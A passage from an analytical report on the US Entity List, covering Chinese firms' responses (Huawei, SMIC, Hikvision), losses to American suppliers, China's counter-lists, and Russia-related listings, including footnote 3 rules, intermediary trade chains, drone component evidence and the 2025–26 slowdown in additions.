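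Some of these results can be reconciled. A company can file more patents without spending more on research, especially in China, where local governments long paid companies to file them. Patent counts also include minor inventions, so a company that loses its American partners may keep its count up with less valuable work. Han and colleagues describe a similar pattern among Chinese firms generally. As the two countries' technology separated, Chinese firms patented more but earned less, because they spent money reinventing things they could previously have bought.

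Chinese innovation was becoming less dependent on the United States long before Huawei's listing, which also complicates the question. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier scientific papers. In 2000, papers written in China accounted for 1 percent of the matches and American papers for 32 percent. The Chinese share overtook the American share in 2021, and by 2025 the shares were 26 percent and 17 percent.

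A researcher who compared Chinese companies before and after 2019 without a control group could easily mistake this trend for an effect of the listings. Chen and Esposito did not test the effect of the list, and they measured reliance on science, not on machines. A Chinese chip engineer may work entirely from Chinese papers and still need a Dutch machine to make the chip. Their results suggest that restricting access to American research would now do less harm in most fields. By 2025, Chinese patents in semiconductors and artificial intelligence already drew more on Chinese papers than on American ones. The exceptions were biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing, where Chinese patents still drew slightly more on American papers.

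China did depend on the United States for older ideas. Of those more than ten years old, 41 percent had first appeared in the United States and 3 percent in China. Of the newer ideas, 46 percent came from China and 12 percent from the United States.

The conflict also seems to have discouraged American and Chinese companies from seeking patents in each other's countries. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 percent compared with Chinese applications to the European and world patent offices. The study compared fields of technology, so it can't separate the effect of the Entity List from that of other restrictions on the same fields.

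### Huawei after the chip rules

Huawei's shares do not trade on any exchange, but the company publishes annual reports, so its financial results are easy to follow. The figures below are in billions of yuan.

| Year | Total revenue | Phones and other consumer products | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | 467 | 132 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 | 142 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 | 143 |
| 2022 | 642 | 215 | 162 |
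| 2023 | 704 | 252 | 165 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 | 180 |

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, but Huawei's revenue grew that year and the next. Chinese customers bought more Huawei phones, and foreign foundries could still make the company's chips. Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, which hurt sales outside China, and Huawei developed its own operating system.

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, the first full year after the foreign direct product rule cut it off from those foundries, and its consumer revenue fell by half. Part of the drop came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough parts for it. The listing alone therefore did much less damage than the listing combined with control over foreign-made chips.

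Huawei raised its research spending every year, even when its revenue was falling, and by 2022 a quarter of its revenue went to research. Huawei differed in this from the average company in Hayakawa and Yang's study, but its response fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that strong innovators coped better. Huawei had the money, engineers and political support to replace what it had lost, and few small electronics makers on the list had any of these.

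In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had used a 7-nanometer process. Huawei's total revenue in 2024 was only 3 percent below its 2020 peak, partly because of new businesses such as car technology. Its consumer revenue was still 30 percent below its 2020 level.

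### SMIC and the machines it could still buy

SMIC had never been able to buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it made the Huawei processor with an older type of machine, exposing each layer of the chip several times to print finer patterns. This method is slower and more expensive and usually produces more faulty chips, but a state-backed foundry with a customer like Huawei can accept these drawbacks.

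SMIC's listing did little to stop this, because the older machines also made ordinary chips and so escaped the presumption of denial. Many came from the Dutch company ASML and were outside American rules at the time. Researchers at the New York Federal Reserve cite ASML as an example of how listed Chinese companies got around the controls by buying more from foreign companies that the rules did not cover. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales only several years later, after American pressure.

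SMIC's revenue doubled from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $8.0 billion in 2024, largely because Chinese companies wanted a domestic supplier. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 38 percent in 2022 to 18 percent in 2024, as it paid for new factories and sold ordinary chips in a crowded market. In late 2025, TechInsights reported that SMIC was making a denser version of its 7-nanometer chip for a newer Huawei phone. The leading Taiwanese and South Korean foundries had been making even denser chips for years.

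The cases of Huawei and SMIC show that the listings delayed advanced Chinese chips and made them more expensive but did not prevent them. Nobody can measure the delay precisely, because nobody knows how quickly China would have developed such chips without the listings.

### American suppliers lost more than the listed customers

A listing also hurts American companies that sell to the listed firm. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Federal Reserve staff report revised in 2025, studied US companies with at least one Chinese customer that BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. They linked 92 of the listed Chinese companies to 358 American suppliers, and compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size, in the same industries, that exported to other Chinese customers.

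The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as BIS intended, but they also cut back on the rest of their Chinese business. After a listing, the number of relationships they ended with unlisted Chinese customers rose by 50 to 75 percent compared with similar companies, and the number they started with new Chinese customers fell by 60 to 68 percent. Crosignani and colleagues suggest the suppliers feared that an unlisted buyer might pass goods to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable, or that BIS might list the buyer next.

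The economists found no sign that American suppliers replaced their Chinese customers with American or allied ones in the three years after a listing. The suppliers had no more customers at home than before, and their shares of customers in Europe and allied Asian countries did not rise. Supporters of export controls sometimes hope for such a shift.

Investors expected this to be costly. From ten trading days before a listing to twenty days after it, the share prices of affected suppliers fell by 2.5 percent more than the movement of the wider market would predict. That was a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. These are losses in market value, and are much larger than any one year's lost profit. A few very large companies probably account for much of the total, since a 2.5 percent fall worth $857 million implies an average supplier worth about $34 billion.

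The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with those of similar companies, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. This suggests that managers responded to the loss of Chinese sales by cutting staff but did not change their long-term plans.

One choice in the study makes a finding of harm more likely. BIS often lists subsidiaries of the same Chinese group at different times. For most of the annual results, the economists counted a supplier as affected only if the first of these listings was also the one that hurt its share price most. This excluded 17 of 156 suppliers, mostly ones to which the first listing mattered little. The economists say that including them gave similar but less precise results. They also counted listings on the Unverified List, which has milder effects, so the average harm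 they found is probably smaller than that of the Entity List alone.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no harm to innovation at about thirty chip firms. This does not necessarily contradict the Federal Reserve study, which measured different things. A company can lose sales, jobs and market value and still keep its research budget, and the economists' finding about buildings and equipment is consistent with this. The two studies also covered different companies. Chip firms benefited from the boom in demand for AI, while the suppliers in the Federal Reserve study include makers of industrial machinery and electronic equipment that did not.

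The conflict is more direct with *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster on 160 publicly traded American suppliers. It reports that both their innovation and financial performance declined. Suppliers of companies on the Entity List are more exposed to a lost customer than chip firms in general, which may explain part of the difference. Budget cuts also take years to affect patents, so the findings could still change.

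Forecasts of larger losses depend on assumptions about what the government will do next. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, uses an economic model to estimate how much revenue and research spending American chipmakers would lose if they were cut off from China's commercial market. That cutoff has not happened, and the Entity List covers only part of that market.

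### Cameras, cotton and the missing data

These studies do not show how the human rights and South China Sea listings compare with the listings of chip and telecommunications companies. Albertson and colleagues sorted companies by industry, though they could have sorted them by the reason BIS gives for most listings. An electronics company in their sample might be on the list for selling cameras to the police in Xinjiang, supplying the Chinese navy or sending parts to Iran.

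These studies almost entirely miss the listed clothing factories, and the listed police bureaus have no revenue to measure. Albertson and colleagues left clothing makers out of the comparison group because they considered them too different from companies facing export controls, although BIS had listed Hetian Taida Apparel and Changji Esquel Textile. The Federal Reserve study covers only listed companies with known American suppliers, mostly in telecommunications, transportation and electronics. It would not include a factory that bought little from America but sold its clothes there, even if the factory lost most of its customers.

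The surveillance companies are easier to follow because some are publicly traded. Hikvision's revenue rose from 58 billion yuan in 2019, the year BIS listed it, to 92 billion in 2024, though its profit was slightly lower than in 2019. That was a much better result than the average company's 58 percent fall. Chinese government bodies are large customers of Hikvision, and unlike Huawei, it could still buy many foreign-made chips without an American license.

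Other governments also restricted Hikvision's cameras, so the effect of the Entity List is hard to isolate even for one company. But the comparison with Huawei suggests that the type of restriction and the company's need for American technology matter more than the reason for the listing. A company that was listed for human rights abuses and needed advanced foreign chips would probably suffer more than a chip company that did not need them.

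The South China Sea listings are even harder to assess. The construction companies belong to a large state-owned group whose accounts combine thousands of projects, and the group could buy dredgers and cranes in China. The listings also came after most of the islands were finished, so even a large financial effect on the builders would be weak evidence that the policy succeeded.

### China's own blacklists

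On May 31, 2019, fifteen days after BIS listed Huawei, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would create an "Unreliable Entity List" of foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese firms for non-commercial reasons. It published the rules on September 19, 2020, five days after the deadline for foreign foundries to deliver Huawei's chips. Under them, the ministry could list a foreign company for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for breaking off normal business with Chinese companies or discriminating against them. It could ban a listed company from trading with or investing in China, fine it and keep its staff out of the country.

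Under the rules, China could in theory list American suppliers for obeying a US listing, but it did not list anybody for more than two years. In February 2023 it listed its first two companies, the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, for selling weapons to Taiwan. Neither did much business in China. Beijing did not list the American chip companies that had stopped supplying Huawei, probably because other Chinese companies still needed their products.

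The list came closer to its original purpose in February 2025, when the ministry added PVH, the American owner of the clothing brands Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. The ministry had been investigating PVH for boycotting Xinjiang cotton. A clothing company can therefore face an American import ban for using Xinjiang cotton and a Chinese penalty for publicly refusing to use it. The threat of a Chinese penalty matters more for the human rights measures than for the chip rules, because China can do without a foreign clothing brand more easily than without a foreign chip.

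China also copied the Entity List more directly. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government restrict exports of dual-use goods to named foreign buyers. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026), an alert by an American law firm, compares the resulting Controlled Party List to the Entity List. The ministry can name buyers that break the conditions of a sale, endanger China's security or use the goods for terrorism, and Chinese exporters can apply for licenses to supply them. In 2025 China added 82 entities to the list, many during that year's trade dispute with the United States.

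China has since extended the practice to other countries. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a running record of the country's trade measures, shows that China added 20 Japanese entities to its list in February 2026, seven from the European Union in April, and ten American and 16 Japanese entities in June. China put another 20 Japanese entities on a separate watch list, similar to the American Unverified List. China now uses its own list to put pressure on American allies, much as American officials had used the Entity List against companies in allied countries.

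### The blocking rules of January 2021

On January 9, 2021, the Ministry of Commerce issued rules to counter foreign laws that reach beyond their territory. They resemble a 1996 European Union law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. If a foreign law stops a Chinese company from doing normal business with a company in a third country, the Chinese company must report it to the ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then order people in China not to comply with the foreign law. A Chinese company that loses money because someone complies anyway can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

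The rules fit some parts of the Entity List better than others. For example, if a Chinese distributor wanted to resell an American part to a listed company in Malaysia, American law would forbid the sale without a license, but the ministry could order the distributor to ignore that law. The distributor would then risk a lawsuit in China if it refused the sale, or being added to the Entity List itself if it went ahead.

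The rules do much less for Huawei. Its main problem was that a foundry in Taiwan would not deliver its chips, and the ministry had little power over a foundry whose most important machines and customers were American. A Chinese court could award damages, but it could not make the foundry produce chips or make an American company sell to Huawei from the United States. China could threaten the American company's business in China, but that would discourage the foreign investment Beijing wanted.

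### Replacing foreign suppliers

Beijing's most expensive response was to replace foreign technology, an effort it had begun before the listings. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for the domestic share of important parts and materials. After the United States listed Fujian Jinhua and Huawei, the government raised a second round of about 204 billion yuan for the fund in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The 2021 five-year plan made technological self-reliance a central goal.

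The listings also gave private companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Before 2018, a Chinese phone maker had little to gain from buying an inferior Chinese chip when a better American one was available. After Huawei was listed, even an unlisted company could see the value of a second supplier, because its American supply might stop overnight. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers to replace American ones, and that the listed companies' existing non-American suppliers earned more revenue after the listings.

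Han and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the targeted firms also became more productive and produced more original inventions, the opposite of what the United States wanted. The poster *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that innovation improved among both the Chinese suppliers and the Chinese competitors of listed companies, and that state-owned companies led the gains. State-owned companies are also the most likely to receive subsidies or political instructions to innovate, so the poster cannot show how much of the improvement came from losing American supplies.

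The 2008 warning that foreign companies might "design out" American parts was roughly right for the listed companies and their suppliers, but China still needed foreign parts. It imported about $312 billion of chips in 2018 and about $386 billion in 2024, according to Chinese customs figures. Some of the increase came from chips used in phones and computers that China exported, and some may have come from stockpiling in case of further listings.

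## 2022 to 2024: listings over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine

Since 2014, the United States had restricted Russian arms makers and oil companies mostly by adding them to the Entity List. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States started requiring licenses to send whole categories of goods, including microchips, to any buyer in Russia, listed or not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept using the list for two things the country-wide controls did badly. It listed Russian military suppliers to control goods that other countries made for them, and it listed foreign traders who bought American goods for Russia.

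By the count of CNAS, BIS added an average of 243 Russian parties a year from 2022 through 2024. In 2025 it added none.

### Footnote 3

The country-wide controls on Russia were already broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a license to send Russia anything in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, from electronics and computers to marine equipment and aircraft parts. BIS would refuse nearly all applications, except those for a few purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian aid. For Russian military buyers, the requirement covered almost everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary EAR99 goods. The main exceptions were food, medicine and some consumer encryption products.

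A company that knew its customer was a Russian tank factory therefore needed a license to sell it a box of screws, even if the factory was not on the list. Listing the factory helped cover sellers who did not know what it was. It also let BIS add a "footnote 3" marking, which put the factory under a new foreign direct product rule. BIS had developed this kind of rule in 2020, for use against Huawei, to control goods made abroad with American technology.

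The February 2022 notice created two such rules for Russia, one that applied to the whole country but left out EAR99 goods, and another that included those goods but applied only to parties marked with footnote 3. The second rule covered foreign-made goods produced with American technology or software from any category of the control list, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. The Huawei rule had drawn on only three categories. BIS would deny every license application under the footnote 3 rule.

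The table shows the rules on the first day for sellers who knew where their goods were going. "Made in India" stands for goods made in any country without an exemption.

| Goods | License for an unlisted civilian buyer in Russia? | License for an arms maker with footnote 3? |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft part on the control list | Yes | Yes |
| American hand tools, EAR99 | No | Yes |
| Aircraft part on the control list, made in India with covered American technology | Yes | Yes |
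| Hand tools, EAR99, made in India with covered American technology | No | Yes |

BIS later extended the country-wide controls to many EAR99 goods, which narrowed the difference for American exporters.

BIS moved 45 Russian defense bodies at once from the Military End-User List to the Entity List. The first list required a license only for a specified set of items, while the new requirement covered all items subject to the EAR, including foreign-made goods under the footnote 3 rule. Exporters already knew the names, so the move mattered mainly because it brought many more goods under control.

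### The allies' exemption

BIS exempted companies in 32 countries from both Russian foreign direct product rules: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It had determined that their governments were "committed to implementing substantially similar export controls", though some had not yet done so when BIS granted the exemption.

Unlike the Huawei rules, the 2022 arrangement let a German machine maker follow German and EU law, with a German official deciding its case. This spared allied governments an argument about American law applying on their territory, but it made the controls depend on dozens of governments checking shipments with equal care.

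The exemption applied to countries, but BIS could still list individual companies in them. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* for 2023 counts four companies in Finland and three in Germany among those listed that year for helping Russia. The bigger gap was in countries that did not adopt matching controls, including China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and most of Central Asia. Traders there could buy from American and European suppliers who had no reason to suspect them.

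### The Russian additions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its largest additions in the first weeks of the war. Its *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia* (2022) added 91 parties in early March. That month BIS also extended the controls to Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, and listed two Belarusian military end users (Federal Register, 2022).

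The next round took effect on April 1 and covered 120 parties in Russia and Belarus. According to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 120 Entities Aiding Russian Military Effort*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused them of acquiring or trying to acquire American items for the two countries' militaries. BIS's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2022) gave 95 of them footnote 3 because the End-User Review Committee had determined they were military end users. In 2014, BIS had usually justified listing an arms maker by its industry. The 2022 notices used the same reasoning, but the consequence was much heavier.

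CNAS's annual counts show how the emphasis changed.

| Year | Russian parties added | Parties outside Russia added over the war | Of these, in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 374 | No comparable count | No comparable count |
| 2023 | 207 | 107 | 60 |
| 2024 | 147 | 135 | 59 |
| 2025 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The 2022 figure alone is more than twice the roughly 150 names that BIS added over Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. The number probably fell later because few obvious Russian targets were left. In 2023, 191 of the 207 Russian additions were still military end users, but BIS had already listed most of the large arms makers.

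Some of the later additions were companies that the Treasury had already put on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which freezes assets. In August 2024 BIS added 50 such companies, among them the helicopter engine maker Klimov and the makers of Mil and Kamov helicopters. BIS already required a license to send them any item subject to the EAR, but it explained that this requirement, which was tied to the Treasury's list, did not trigger the footnote 3 rule. Until BIS put a helicopter plant on the Entity List, a factory in India could sell the plant EAR99 parts made with American technology without a US license.

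### Foreign traders as "military end users"

Russian arms makers bought through intermediaries because direct sales to Russia of most of the goods they wanted were now illegal. In September 2022 BIS changed its rules so it could list companies in other countries as Russian or Belarusian military end users, with a footnote 3 designation. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Third Country Companies and Governments Warned on Russia Export Controls*, BIS promised to "aggressively apply" the controls to anyone who supplied replacements for goods that the allies had banned.

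The "military end user" label fitted trading companies badly. A Shenzhen company that resells chips to a Russian importer does not use the chips and is not part of an army. In August 2024 BIS added a more accurate category, the "procurement entity". Its *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) extended the footnote 3 rule to listed parties that pose a significant risk of supplying or diverting goods to the two countries' defense buyers. The new category also sets a lower bar, because BIS no longer has to judge that a trader supports a military end use, only that it might supply a network that does.

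Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong, were by far the largest group. In 2023 BIS listed 60 of them for helping Russian buyers evade the controls, compared with five companies in Armenia and three each in Turkey, the Emirates and Uzbekistan. By contrast, the Treasury's Russia-related sanctions that year froze the assets of 42 parties in the Emirates, 38 in China and 28 in Turkey. The most likely explanation is that Russia used the Emirates and Turkey to move money as well as goods, and a license requirement does not restrict money transfers.

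The Treasury was also the busier agency. In 2024 it designated 529 parties outside Russia under its Russia programs, according to CNAS, against 135 that BIS added for supporting the war. An asset freeze can scare off a trader's bank, while an Entity List entry affects the trader only through its suppliers.

The networks BIS targeted varied from round to round. In November 2023 it listed 12 Russian companies and one in Uzbekistan over the supply and development of Russian drones (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports to 13 Entities Restricted*). A year later it added 46 parties, partly for diverting American goods to Russia. Unusually, Turkey had the most, with 14, followed by Russia with 13 and China with 11. The other eight were Indian, Malaysian or Singaporean (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*).

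### The August 2024 rule

The most informative single notice is the one in the Federal Register (2024) of August 27, which added 123 parties under 131 entries.

| Location | Entries | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 63 | 50 arms-industry companies, six connected with the Alabuga drone plant, three in transshipment networks, four other military suppliers |
| China, including Hong Kong | 42 | 37 companies, mostly electronics traders; three addresses; branches of two Iranian dealers |
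| Iran | 11 | Electronics dealers |
| Turkey | 8 | Six trading, freight and other companies; one address; a branch of an Iranian dealer |
| Canada, Crimea, Cyprus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and the Emirates | 1 each | Mostly additional addresses of parties listed elsewhere |

BIS's explanation of why 123 parties have 131 entries is slightly wrong. It says that three parties have two entries each and two have three, which would give 130 entries. The entries show that two parties have two each and three have three.

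All Global Trading Elektronik is one of the parties with three entries, under Turkey, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. According to BIS, it belonged to a network that moved sensitive American technology to Russia. A shipment from Turkey to the company's Kyrgyz office may not look suspicious. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can enter Russia from either country with few checks.

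According to BIS, 32 of the Chinese companies had supplied "U.S.-origin and U.S.-branded components" on behalf of Russian buyers that were under sanctions or tied to the arms industry. The 32 include AllChips, Superchip, Chipgoo Electronics, ICsole Technology and Midas Lighting. A U.S.-branded chip may be made in Asia and never enter the United States, but the footnote 3 rule lets BIS control such a chip when one of these traders buys it.

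The license terms do not match the seriousness of the accusations. BIS accused four Chinese companies and a Canadian one of sending electronics to Russian military-related buyers without the required licenses, and gave them ordinary entries with a presumption of denial. It gave 42 other intermediaries a footnote 3 designation and a flat policy of denial because they posed a significant risk. BIS did not explain the difference in its notice.

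The rule also listed 11 Iranian electronics dealers for supplying American goods to Iran. Some of the goods were in the top tier of the "Common High Priority List", which covers the parts that Russia's military needs most. BIS had found that Iran was buying these American parts and working with Russia to build drones.

### Listing an address

In June 2024 BIS began listing addresses to deal with shell companies. A listed trader can register a new company at the same address, and software that screens for the old name will miss it. BIS listed 15 addresses in China that year and continued to list companies by name. The August rule listed 119 named parties and four addresses, three in China and one in Turkey.

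BIS said it had verified that each address was associated with "a significant number of entities" whose activities risked violating the regulations. Exporters need a license to send anyone at these addresses items on the control list, or ordinary goods listed in a separate supplement because they are useful in drones. Applications face a presumption of denial.

This is narrower than most company entries, which cover all items subject to the EAR. BIS presumably limited it because hundreds of companies in Hong Kong may have the same registered office and share nothing but a secretarial service. An innocent tenant who imports American furniture can probably continue, but one who imports American computers needs a license. Both innocent tenants and smugglers can avoid the address restriction by moving.

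### From a chip factory to Alabuga

On August 12, 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down a jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone over the Kyiv region. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) describes a report on the wreckage by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. HUR says the drone came from the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, the site of the plant whose suppliers and operators BIS had listed two years earlier. One part was a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, a company headquartered in Switzerland. Markings on the chip show that it was made in early February 2026 and assembled and tested in Malaysia.

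Nobody has published the route this chip took. But Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says that Western parts usually reach Russia through "a chain of three or four intermediaries". For a chip sold under an American brand, such a chain might look like this:

1. The brand's owner sells the chip to an authorized distributor in Singapore.
2. The distributor sells it to an electronics trader in Hong Kong.
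3. The trader sells it to a freight and trading company in Turkey.
4. The Turkish company ships it to an importer in Russia.
5. The importer delivers it to the drone plant.

BIS listed the drone plant, but the distributor does not know that the chip will end up there, and the Turkish company and the Russian importer do not care. Every sale from the third step on is probably illegal already, so another prohibition adds little unless it makes somebody afraid of losing business. The Turkish company may have that fear if it has other American suppliers.

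The distributor has the most to lose. It depends on the chipmaker for its stock, and it checks its customers against the list, usually with software. If BIS lists the Hong Kong trader, the distributor stops selling to it the same day. A listing therefore works best when it names the first dishonest buyer in the chain, because that buyer's supplier will still comply.

That buyer is also the easiest to replace. It can order under another name, and if BIS has listed its address, it can rent another. The Turkish company can also find a different trader in Hong Kong. Each change takes some time and adds to what the Russian buyer pays. BIS has to discover the new name, put it to the committee and publish it. The controls work only if BIS can do this about as fast as traders can set up companies.

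Little more than six months passed between the chip's manufacture and the drone's last flight, including shipping, resale, assembly in Russia and any time in storage. Timing chips in the same drone, with markings consistent with the American maker CTS, dated from as late as March. By then BIS had published no additions since October 2025, so the drone is better evidence about a list left without updates than about one that BIS was updating every few weeks.

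### What happened to Russia's imports

Trade records are the best evidence on whether Russia got what it needed. The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, uses Russian customs records of individual shipments, which list producers and sellers as well as countries. In a January 2024 report, it estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the components and equipment its arms industry needs, only about 10 percent less than before the full-scale invasion. Imports had fallen steeply in the spring of 2022, then recovered as Russian buyers found new suppliers and routes.

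In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), the economists Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov compared EU, British and US exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan before and after the sanctions. Exports of goods that the West had banned for Russia rose more than exports of other goods, as one would expect if traders were sending them on to Russia. But the increase was small next to the fall in direct sales to Russia. Most of the replacement goods must have come by another route, and China is the obvious candidate. BIS's listings fit this, with 60 Chinese parties in 2023 and only a handful in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

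A dollar total doesn't show what Russia paid for each item. Economists at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia and to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by an average of 87 percent for Russia and 9 percent for other countries, which implies a markup of about 72 percent for Russian buyers (1.87 divided by 1.09). If a similar markup applied to everything in the KSE Institute's total, Russia was getting far fewer goods for nearly the same money. Some of the rise may come from Russia buying better models within the same customs category, and the markup on any one part could be quite different from the average.

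None of this isolates the Entity List's effect. Country-wide controls, asset freezes, European law and Western companies' decisions to leave Russia all affected the same goods in the same months. A December 2023 executive order also let the Treasury punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. According to CNAS, the Treasury had not used that power against any bank by March 2025, but the threat could raise costs even if BIS listed no one. To measure the list's contribution, a researcher would have to compare individual traders' shipments before and after BIS listed them, and find the companies that took over their customers.

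### American parts in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators get more direct evidence by taking apart captured weapons and reading the markings on the components. Ukraine's prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components from over 30 countries in this way. The Geran-4 from August had at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from American companies, and a newer Geran-5 in September had 81 American parts out of 115.

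Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defense publication, reports in *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026) that a specialist from a Ukrainian engineering regiment examined the nine circuit boards in the computer of another drone of this type. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026), investigators identified 105 components, 80 of them from American companies. Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor, which Texas Instruments bought in 2011, accounted for 61. The investigators found no Russian-made parts. Somebody had tried to rub the markings off many of the processors.

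These counts show that American-designed parts still reach Russian factories, but they are less useful for measuring how many. Investigators can only count parts they can identify, and a cheap resistor counts as much as an expensive processor. An American brand also does not mean that the part came from an American factory or that an American seller knew where it would end up. Old stock can last for years, so the date codes matter. HUR could date 12 of the parts in the August drone, and seven of those were from 2026.

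Vishay, the American company that made a diode in that drone dated to mid-February 2026, told the Kyiv Independent that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022. It did not explain how the diode got into the drone, and may well not know.

### Delay and cost, or failure

Officials who defend the controls argue that Russia has to pay more, wait longer and accept worse substitutes, and that paying middlemen leaves it less money for shells. They rarely claim that the controls have cut Russia off. The price evidence supports their argument, as does the high share of Chinese parts in the older, propeller-driven Geran-2, which reached 65 percent of the drone's foreign electronics by May 2026. If Russian engineers redesigned the drone around Chinese parts, they presumably did so because American ones had become expensive or hard to obtain reliably.

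In the August 2024 notice, BIS presented the Alabuga plant as a sign that the controls had an effect, writing that Russia had sought Iran's help in building it "as a result" of them. A critic can read the plant as a sign that the controls fell short. BIS said that the plant was meant to produce thousands of Shahed-136 attack drones, and by 2026 it was making faster, jet-powered models in which more than 70 percent of the foreign parts were American. Russia's need for foreign parts gave the United States leverage, but the United States did not use it well enough to keep the parts out.

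Much of the disagreement is about how much a markup matters. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 to build, including $2,000 of foreign chips. If the price of the chips rises by 87 percent, the drone costs $1,740 more, or about 3.5 percent, and no government at war would cancel an order over that. The markup matters far more when the controlled item is a large part of the cost, as with an advanced machine tool, or when not enough of it can be bought at any price. A partial blockade can also leave the military unaffected, because the state can supply arms factories first and let car and appliance makers go short.

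The other disagreement is over whether the controls failed or the government failed to enforce them. Vlasiuk wants other countries to prosecute the intermediaries and hold manufacturers responsible for where their parts end up. Since January 2025 BIS has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million, while fining Applied Materials alone $252 million for shipments to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but little of that money came from Russia cases.

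The evidence so far suggests that the controls made Russia's imports more expensive and pushed them onto longer routes without stopping them. For cheap, widely sold chips, this seems to have done little to limit drone production. The case that the controls worked is stronger for expensive, specialized equipment with few makers. That case also depends on a comparison with the weapons Russia would have built without the controls, which nobody can observe directly.

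### Five listings, then none

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Russia-related additions almost stopped. BIS listed no Russian parties that year and only five parties elsewhere, in Turkey, the Emirates and India, for violating the controls on Russia. CNAS attributes this to reluctance to raise tensions with Moscow during peace talks over Ukraine. On February 5, 2025, the Justice Department disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, the unit that prosecuted violations of the Russia sanctions and export controls. But the administration kept most of the Biden-era controls, and in October 2025 it put the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil on the Treasury's SDN List.

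The decline went beyond Russia. BIS added 82 parties in two sets of revisions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, according to a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. By late June 2026 it had made none for eight months. They argue that a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the relevant companies because smugglers keep changing intermediaries.

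Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that the interagency committee had approved listings that the Commerce Department did not publish, and that more than 100 companies were waiting. One of its sources said they included several Chinese companies that had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. The source considered listing such little-known companies especially important because an American supplier might have no other way of learning what they did.

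The reason in these cases had more to do with China than with Russia. According to people familiar with the matter, Kessler had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Most of the foreign companies supplying Russia were Chinese, so a truce with China also protected Russia's suppliers. BIS told Reuters that it used the Entity List and its other tools daily against "bad actors".

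BIS ended the gap on November 25, 2026, by listing Megaspeed and six other Asian companies, none of them over Russia. On the same day, the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced trade restrictions on 15 more Russian entities for supporting the arms industry. A week later, Britain added 17 names to its Russia sanctions, beginning with CNC Plus, a company in Yekaterinburg (FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026)).

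## 2023 to 2026: renamed firms, subsidiaries and the suspended ownership rule

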